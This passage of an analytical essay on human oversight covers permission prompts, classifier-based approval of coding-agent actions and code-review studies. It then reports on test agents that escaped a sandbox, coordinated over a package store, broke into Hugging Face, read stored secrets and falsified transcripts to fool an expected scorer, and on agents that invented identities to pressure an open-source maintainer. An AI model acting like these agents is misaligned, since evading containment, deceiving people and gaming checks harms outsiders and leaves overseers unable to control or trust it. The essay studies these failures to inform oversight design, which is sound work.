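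The case does support the claim's premise about standards. A reviewer who faithfully applied the department's method would have approved the A$5,200 demand, because the arithmetic was correct and the error was in the method. Having more staff check the arithmetic would have put a human in the loop without changing the debts. The royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned the method's designers in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation.

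Some reviewers did apply the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal. Carney knew the law and could correct an individual case, but he had no authority over the scheme. Decisions at his level were unpublished and set no binding precedent, so the ruling freed only the person who had appealed, and the department kept sending notices to everyone else.

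Litigation that the government could not confine to one person stopped the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid brought a case in the Federal Court for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a debt calculated by averaging. In November 2019 the department told staff to stop raising debts based on averaging alone, and days later the government conceded in court that Amato's debt was not valid. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million.

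## Developers who approve the actions of coding agents

Coding agents should be easier to supervise than risk scores. The supervisor is usually the programmer who set the task and will have to deal with the result. Programmers can read what the agent proposes, whereas a ministry may keep the formula behind a risk score secret, and they don't have to justify a refusal to a boss in writing. An agent that asks permission also waits for the answer, so a programmer who notices a dangerous action can stop it. The capacity claim multiplies the chances of detecting a harmful action, acting in time and having the authority to act. The last two are close to 100% here, so the share of harm stopped depends almost entirely on detection.

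### What a permission prompt shows

Much of the evidence concerns Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits a project's files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original arrangement, in which the agent asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. The prompt shows the command, and the user can approve it, reject it or click "don't ask again".

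Developers may not be able to tell whether a command is safe just by reading it. For example, "git reset --hard" discards any changes that the programmer has not yet saved to the project's history, which could be nothing or a day's work. In another example, which Anthropic adapted from its internal log of incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. To catch this, a reviewer would have to notice that the branches were on the server and remember that the request was vague.

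Developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of something else. This leads to approval fatigue, and many users respond by removing the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had by June 2026 written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Five percent allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In much ordinary use, therefore, no human reviewed the agent's actions before they ran, although the product's default settings called for such review.

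### One dangerous command per tester

To find out how well people review the prompts they do see, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Once in each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. This is a large planted-error test of the kind that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

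The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same 1,053 commands to auto mode, a feature in which an automated classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people rejected 6 that it allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
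|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company runs a command only when both the classifier and a person allow it, the two checks together stop 943 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stops 89.0%, so having people read every prompt stops 6 more commands.

A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, people would have rejected about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they rejected 6. These commands seem to have been harder for people as well.

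Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rejection rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but it can't explain why testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands when they had only just begun. They may not have read the prompts, or may have read them without seeing the danger, and rest wouldn't solve either problem.

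Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show it. If the command appeared after a set amount of time, testers who clicked quickly would have gone through more prompts by then, and part of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

The bigger reservations concern the setting. Anthropic sells the product and used the results to justify changing it. The testers had nothing to lose because they worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs. A developer whose own database is at risk might check more carefully. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The test also covered only clearly dangerous commands, which the classifier is designed to block. Finally, the published results don't include how many harmless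 commands each side refused, and a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything.

Because of these limitations, the exact size of the gap between the testers and the classifier is doubtful, but only a very large bias would close it. If real developers were four times as attentive as the testers, they would catch about 54% of dangerous commands, still far below the classifier's 89%.

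Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are more realistic than the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the job. Someone about to change a live database has good reason to turn on manual approval, and that alone would put more dangerous work in the manual group.

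### Why users reject plans and approve commands

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely and that many approve commands by reflex.

A 3% refusal rate doesn't by itself show that users approve commands without reading them, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. If 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses 1%, so a user who refuses 3% is already refusing more than a perfect reviewer would. Telling a careful user with a well-behaved agent from someone who clicks without reading required a planted error, because both can have the same approval rate.

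Developers often reject an agent's plan because they want a different design, not because they have caught an error. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The developers described planning as a negotiation. They ask the agent why it proposed two components when one might do, correct its approach, and sometimes write the crucial code themselves to show what they mean. Rejecting a plan is a normal step in that process, so a user who rejects four plans in ten may simply have disliked those designs without finding anything dangerous in them.

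The contrast shows that the same population of users will object readily when a decision is large enough to care about and easy to change. This supports asking people about plans and leaving most commands to some other check. But a sound plan protects the user only if the agent follows it, and a plan to tidy up a project doesn't list every file the agent will later delete.

### A classifier in place of the prompt

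On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, so developers' approval is now a fallback by default. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit them inside the project without a check, because developers can see and undo bad edits in the project's version history. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, a language model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at more length about any action it blocked. Anthropic tried an early version on 10,000 real actions by its own employees. The quick decision blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the longer reasoning reduced this to 0.4%. At least on Anthropic's own work, the classifier therefore combined high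 detection with few blocks of harmless actions.

The longer reasoning also missed more of the real dangers. Anthropic had collected 52 actions in which an agent, trying to help, had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick decision missed 6.6% of these and the full process missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had approved. Someone who says "clean up the PR", for example, has asked for tidier code but hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The sample is small, but these cases are more like everyday problems than tests with planted commands are.

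This is why Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a person who reviews every action carefully. Its August announcement claims that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure, but it compares the classifier with what users typically do. Anthropic still advises people there to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The concession and the August claim can both be right if only a few users review every action carefully.

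The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results its tools return. When Anthropic left this material in, the classifier did worse on actions that overstepped the user's wishes. An agent can give a persuasive reason for deleting something, such as that the user implicitly approved it earlier. This matters for human reviewers too, because they usually get the explanation along with the action, and many rely on it.

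In auto mode, people can still define which servers and code repositories the agent may trust and which actions it may never take. Passi and Singh call this steering. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. That user may not have looked at the session for hours and now has to judge the actions that the classifier kept blocking. Bainbridge described the same problem for plant operators who have to take over from an automatic system when something goes wrong.

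### Checking finished code

A permission prompt covers one command, but many of an agent's mistakes are in the code it writes. No single line may look dangerous, and the program may run without errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied whether people find such mistakes. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two, and passed all the provided tests but contained a silent defect in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

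In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task wouldn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance wouldn't come to zero as it should.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The other 43 failures weren't the result of idleness, since participants nearly always did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got:

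| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The largest drop is between the first two rows. Many participants reran an old example or told the agent to check its own code, without asking what specifically might be wrong. In nine tasks out of ten, they would have looked diligent to an employer reading the activity log.

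The reviewers' confidence was also unreliable. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. More skilled programmers did better, with beginners fixing 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the rest, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing it.

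These detection rates are much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but they measure different things. Participants in the smaller study had one piece of work to check and knew that checking it was part of the job. The result also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, as participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another. The finding that people can be actively involved and confident but still wrong does apply beyond the study.

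### Shortcuts under a growing pile of code

The experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked. They focused on writing instructions and planning beforehand, and on reviewing the code afterwards. To keep the review manageable, they gave the agent small tasks that they could test separately.

Even so, they found reviewing hard. One developer wanted to change something as small as a font size and spent a long time working out code that he or she hadn't written. Asking the agent to fix a fault doesn't end the review, because the agent may alter other parts of the program along the way, and the developer has to read it all again. The developers had developed four shortcuts:

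- If the agent's plan is good, they assume that the agent followed it.
- If the code passes its tests, they treat it as correct.
- They skim the code and the agent's summary for anything that looks odd.
- In an unfamiliar language or library, they trust the agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as sensible ways to cope with more code than anyone could read, and they surely are for a throwaway prototype. Several developers applied stricter standards to code that others would depend on, and one read and approved every line. But the experiment with silent defects indicates that the second shortcut can be risky, since all of those defects passed the tests. The fourth is riskier still, because developers do the least checking on code they are least equipped to judge. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading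 every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so developers at other companies may have different habits.

More output means more code to review. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, users of the feature submit about 25% more pull requests, which are bundles of changes that a colleague usually reviews before they join the main program. If a team that used to review 100 of these a week now receives 125 and spends the same number of hours on them, each gets a fifth less attention. The teams that adopted auto mode may have been more productive to begin with, so the feature may not have caused the whole increase. Still, the developer who runs the agent works faster while colleagues have more to read. This is a small example, within one firm, of the kind of problem the scope claim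 describes, because every pull request may be acceptable and the difficulty comes from their number. A manager can limit that number or pay for more reviewers, but nobody can do this as easily for a whole market.

### Clearer displays and closer watching

If reviewers have too much text to read, a better display might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to build one for Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

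In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which the standard record of its steps didn't make obvious. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of those three arrived at the right figure.

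Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and the assumptions the agent had made. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays, but participants' explanations are consistent with the result. People who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. Anthropic had found the same weakness in its classifier and could respond by deleting the agent's explanations, but human reviewers complained of feeling lost without them.

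The final study put the checklist into a full interface, with links to the relevant screenshots, and compared it with the standard display. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the checklist, compared with 271 with the standard display. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but with 12 participants the difference is too small and uncertain to count as an improvement. Participants' confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. One likely reason is that the checklist followed the agent's account, so reviewers saw a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met.

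Watching the agent live also has drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate websites on pages with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate the user. One agent, asked to subscribe to a content creator, also consented to personalised advertising because it treated consent as compulsory. Agents tended to fall for these designs because they prioritised finishing the task, whereas people fell for them out of habit and haste. A second check should help here because people and agents fail for different reasons, and the pair did avoid more manipulation when a person watched the agent and could take over. But Tang and colleagues also found that supervision narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load, and some manipulative designs still worked.

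### The argument that supervising erodes skill

All these studies measure supervisors as they are now, but Mitchell and colleagues worry that supervisors' judgement and skill will decline as agents take over the work that used to keep them in practice.

There is good evidence that skill matters. In the experiment on silent defects, programming skill was associated with better detection, whereas experience with agents was not. The approval data and the interviews also suggest that supervision soon becomes routine. How fast skill erodes remains unclear. A fall from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts shows attention flagging within a session, which is too short for developers to lose programming skill. To show that skill erodes, researchers would have to follow the same developers for months or years, which none of these experiments and interviews did. One participant in the preliminary interviews by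 Dissanayake and colleagues did say that their coding skills were getting rusty from generating everything with AI. This is a reason to run a longer study, but one person's account doesn't show that skill erodes among developers generally.

The distinction matters because a tired reviewer recovers after a break, but one who has lost the skill, or never acquired it, needs practice writing code without the agent. That practice takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save the employer. The sources are also less independent than they appear, because Samir Passi co-wrote this argument, the interview study and the Data & Society primer on oversight.

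Mitchell and colleagues answer two objections besides the one that people will adapt. One is that the problem lies in the tools, so better explanations and logs will solve it. They agree in part, but reply that using explanations takes the same abilities that reviewers are losing, that explanations can be wrong, and that they do nothing about long shifts or unqualified reviewers. The browser study supports them on one point, since the better display made reviewers faster and more confident but not reliably more accurate.

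The other objection is that human oversight will become obsolete once developers have trained AI systems to do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has shown that such training works, and that much of it relies on the approval of human raters, whose judgement is itself in question. This is a better response to the claim that agents will become faultless than to the more modest claim that an automated check need only be better than the person it replaces. They recommend automated checks as a supplement to human review, for matters that require no judgement. Anthropic's classifier goes further by judging whether a vague remark by the user amounts to consent. It gets this wrong fairly often, but it did far better than people on the planted commands. Anyone who wants to keep people in charge of approvals has to explain what people contribute that outweighs this difference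 in performance.

One reason to have people approve actions is that they might catch failures the classifier's designers didn't foresee. The experiment with planted commands can't test this, because its designers thought of every command in advance. But someone who misses five out of six obviously dangerous commands seems unlikely to spot unfamiliar ones reliably, unless their role changes.

### Planted errors and other remedies

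Mitchell and colleagues propose many changes to the job. At high-stakes moments, the software could ask reviewers what evidence would change their minds. It could also batch related actions so that people judge a finished piece of work rather than fragments. Employers could drop output targets, choose reviewers who don't benefit from approval, and watch for signs of fading attention, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues argue for these remedies but don't test them. Some are supported by evidence from elsewhere. For example, earlier experiments on AI advice showed that making people think before they accept a recommendation can reduce overreliance, but users tended to like such systems less.

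Planted errors deserve the closest look because they measure the detection rate directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's experiment shows that the measurement works for a large group. With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

Measuring one person is much harder. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. At one planted error per 50 prompts, even this test takes 1,000 prompts. Planting errors more often would shorten the test, but reviewers might then learn to recognise planted errors and overlook others, which would raise their scores without improving their detection of real errors. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Testing a whole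 team's arrangement would be more sensible for most employers than grading its members, and would also lessen the members' worry about workplace surveillance.

There is little evidence on whether planted errors make people more attentive. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before they did the next three. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They didn't check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. Feedback on missed errors may have caused the improvement, but practice with the tasks could have had the same effect, and there was no comparison group because every participant received the feedback.

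The improvement may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. Only six people had a trouble-free task in between, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. If it holds up, an employer who planted an error once a week would learn how attentive reviewers are but would do little to keep them attentive.

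The same method works on an automated reviewer, without the problem of surveilling people. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones Anthropic's classifier would miss. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, including whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks already seen and a separate set that Apollo had kept back. Those attacks were more malicious than what a coding agent normally does on its own, so 7% is not an estimate of how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

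## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. The agents ran their commands without asking a person to approve them. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could hack and had not meant them to reach the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source.

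Two detailed accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. For the METR investigation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. Information about what OpenAI's staff knew and did therefore comes mostly from the company itself.

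### Who was watching

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, the agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' full ability, so it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and relied on isolation instead. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and could fetch software only through controlled channels such as Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted.

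OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, so people could not have approved each action. Security software monitored the research network and alerted on-call staff, who could investigate and stop a test. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but had focused them on its employees' coding agents rather than on research tests. This was a weak form of human-on-the-loop oversight, because people could step in only if the software alerted them.

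It did tell them, several times:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | ExploitGym agents were probing the internal network and using Artifactory as a message board | Advised that stopping the test wasn't required |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, which had crashed | Took it offline, closed the known holes, resumed tests on 7 July |
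| 17 July | Hugging Face had suffered an attack | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Someone was using Artifactory's accounts in unusual ways | Began stopping ExploitGym five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Files the agents had stored contained Hugging Face credentials | Contacted Hugging Face and blocked the test |

Around 26 May, an internal team had also seen an agent use a message board and had seen agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

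The June alert is the most instructive because detection worked. The software raised an alarm, and the people who investigated correctly found that supposedly isolated agents were passing messages. They could have stopped the test but decided not to. That decision was hard because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to look for weaknesses, so they had to tell improper hacking from the kind OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time.

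In July, staff treated the matter as a security fault, so they closed the holes, rebuilt Artifactory and restarted the tests. That was a sensible response to a fault, but OpenAI had trained some of the agents during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open, and they looked for new ones. They reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about three hours after the first agents that METR later traced started running.

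### Nine days from the breach to the explanation

The agents then had three days to find Hugging Face. They collected login credentials that users had carelessly left in public, and early on Saturday 11 July they tricked one of the company's servers into revealing internal credentials. By the afternoon they were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. In all, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

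Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack, so nobody there stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

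So the people who noticed the attack worked for Hugging Face. They had good reason to look for it and could cut off access to their own systems, but they had no power over the agents. Those agents' successors were soon active inside OpenAI. On 19 July, the alert that finally led to an investigation came at 12:03. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Even after the alert, there was a poor chance of acting in time, which is one of the three factors in the capacity claim.

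This case supports the capacity claim much more than the scope claim. A reviewer who saw an agent log in with someone else's credentials would easily have recognized that as wrong. The harm fell on outsiders, but OpenAI's own rules forbade the actions that caused it.

### What it would have cost to read the messages

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were instances of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and never intended to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

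Suppose OpenAI had known about the board and had assigned people to read it. Leaving the files aside, METR counted about 63,000 messages. The cost depends on the assumed reading time:

| Time per message | Total reading time | Readers needed to finish in 72 hours, without a break | Readers needed on 8-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 175 hours | 3 | 8 |
| 30 seconds | 525 hours | 8 | 22 |
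| 2 minutes | 2,100 hours | 30 | 88 |

The 72 hours reflects the length of the attack, which lasted about three days, although the messages were spread over five. Even 30 seconds is optimistic, because the agents wrote in a dense shorthand of capitals, task numbers and abbreviations that METR's investigators found hard to interpret without a lot of context. The investigators also had longer material to read, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, many of them several million tokens long. If each transcript were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 working years.

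Reviewing every message would have taken a department, but a supervisor with a clear idea of what counted as alarming could have got a useful warning in a few minutes. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages on the board concerned the attack, so a random sample of five would have had a 99% chance of including at least one about it. There was also an earlier sign. The first message on the main board, posted more than two days before the first breach, came from an agent stuck on an impossible task and ended with "SEEK_IDEA". Even without deciphering the rest, a reader could have seen that agents meant to be isolated were writing to each other. But no one was looking at the board, and the people who had found its predecessor in June had not thought the discovery worth stopping a test for.

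The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. These AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One analyst described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR could not rule out that the analysts lied, since the same model had taken part in the attack. Investigators can't read this much material without AI help, so someone has to check the AI's work.

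The record is also less reliable because the agents worked on ways to falsify their transcripts. They assumed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved the task honestly. One method they found made a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such substitutions, all of them small and obvious tests as far as METR could tell. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless OpenAI means a different set of logs.

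The agents had worked out the hidden strings within hours and could have submitted them for full marks, but they expected a scorer that did not exist. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. The expectation of being checked led them to put enormous effort into defeating the check, rather than keeping them honest as one might hope.

### The maintainer who said no

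Less than two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar but smaller problem, and a person did stop the worst of it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

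In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

AISI credits human judgement, good security practice and caution about AI-generated code. I think the setting also helped. Code from a stranger cannot enter such a project until a maintainer accepts it. The maintainer knew the project, could reject the code without asking anyone, and had nothing to gain from accepting it. They were also judging a contribution from someone they had no reason to trust. By contrast, the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, were clicking through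 requests from a tool they were using to get a job done. The position of the maintainer, who was not AISI's supervisor, comes close to meaningful oversight as defined at the start.

However, one refusal isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. Suppose each maintainer has a 90% chance of spotting such an attempt, which would be excellent. An agent that tries ten projects would then have a 65% chance of getting its code into at least one. Trying again takes an agent very little effort, and this one considered taking on a new identity to continue.

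AISI's own staff didn't notice until the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, when their general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They then ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably hold against a more capable agent. It can't yet say how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

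### Limits set before the agent runs

If people can't follow what agents do, they might do better to rely on steering, which means setting limits beforehand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends this idea on philosophical grounds. Its example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every message, she may as well write them herself, but if she only checks overall patterns occasionally, the agent may already have sent a journalist something confidential by the time she looks.

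Baum and colleagues therefore want the supervisor to do much of her work earlier. She writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the rules, constraints and values the agent must work within and the conditions under which it must stop and hand over to her. She can still intervene while the agent is working, but the agenda determines when. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda for next time. Baum and colleagues cite a consensus paper from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, which similarly warns that real-time oversight of highly autonomous systems "may be infeasible" and names containment that puts guardrails in place before deployment as a research frontier.

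On Baum and colleagues' account, whoever sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI would still have to answer for the attack on this account.

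A common objection to steering is that someone has to foresee what might go wrong, and here both organisations failed to do so. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need the instruction. OpenAI had told its agents to use only the specified weakness, and their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope, but over 90% of the 533 agents on the board when the attack got going still joined in. OpenAI had also tried to confine the agents, but any service an agent is allowed to reach is a possible way out, and these agents got out through the package store that OpenAI had let them use.

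This objection is strong against limits that list forbidden acts but weaker against other limits. A developer can cap how many agents run at once, or for how long, without predicting how they will misbehave. OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. It could also have controlled the choice of tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. ExploitGym's developers had estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task and days to spend on it will look for another way to pass, and OpenAI could have seen that risk without predicting the attack on Hugging Face. But some unsolved tasks may only be very hard, and removing them all would also remove the ones that show whether a new model is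 better.

The most useful limit would probably have been a stopping condition, like the rule that halts trading on a stock exchange after a steep fall. A rule such as "if isolated agents communicate, end the test" doesn't depend on knowing which software the agents will use. Somebody still has to detect the communication, as somebody had on 27 June. With such a rule in force, the on-call staff would not have had to weigh the importance of the test against a danger nobody had seen before.

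### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first changes were shutdowns. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym entirely and cut its research sandboxes off from Artifactory. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models involved. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack and of models derived from it. On 29 July staff found another, little-used version from the same family and shut that down too.

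As of late August, OpenAI was also rebuilding its containment, with isolated virtual machines for risky code and two independent layers of network control around them. It was extending its chain-of-thought monitors to training and testing, aiming to cover every case in which a model has access to tools. It aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, with the most serious alerts paging someone at any hour. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI was also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded.

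That reverses the June default, under which a test continued unless someone made the case for stopping it. Now a test is supposed to stop unless someone can show that it is safe to continue. An agent would no longer keep running unsupervised while its supervisor slept. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come well before the agents read the 956 secrets.

The new rule will take a lot of staff time to follow. If a test involves 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff will get 20 false alarms, each with a half-hour deadline. They could start dismissing alarms as readily as tired programmers approve commands, or managers could raise the threshold until the alarms are no longer a nuisance. OpenAI's plan makes authority clearer by specifying who may pause a test, but nobody outside the company has measured how its staff behave under the new rule.

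OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents reasoned very openly about cheating. But OpenAI had already studied this incident at length, and it has not published a comparable figure for kinds of misbehaviour it hasn't seen yet. The monitors also depend on agents continuing to write down what they are up to. METR noticed that agents that took great trouble to falsify their recorded actions made no effort to disguise their thoughts, apparently because they assumed that the scorer wouldn't read them. METR's investigators weren't sure why the agents assumed this, so it is hard to say how long agents will continue to reason so openly.

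## Landlords who approve rents recommended by software

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke OpenAI's own rules, so an attentive supervisor could have noticed. An apartment manager who reviews a recommended rent has a harder job. The rent may be well calculated and good for the landlord, yet tenants across a city may pay too much because competing landlords follow recommendations from the same software. RealPage, a Texas company, sells such software, and its customers could reject any recommendation. This makes RealPage a good test case for the scope claim, that flawless review of single actions can miss harm that many such actions cause together.

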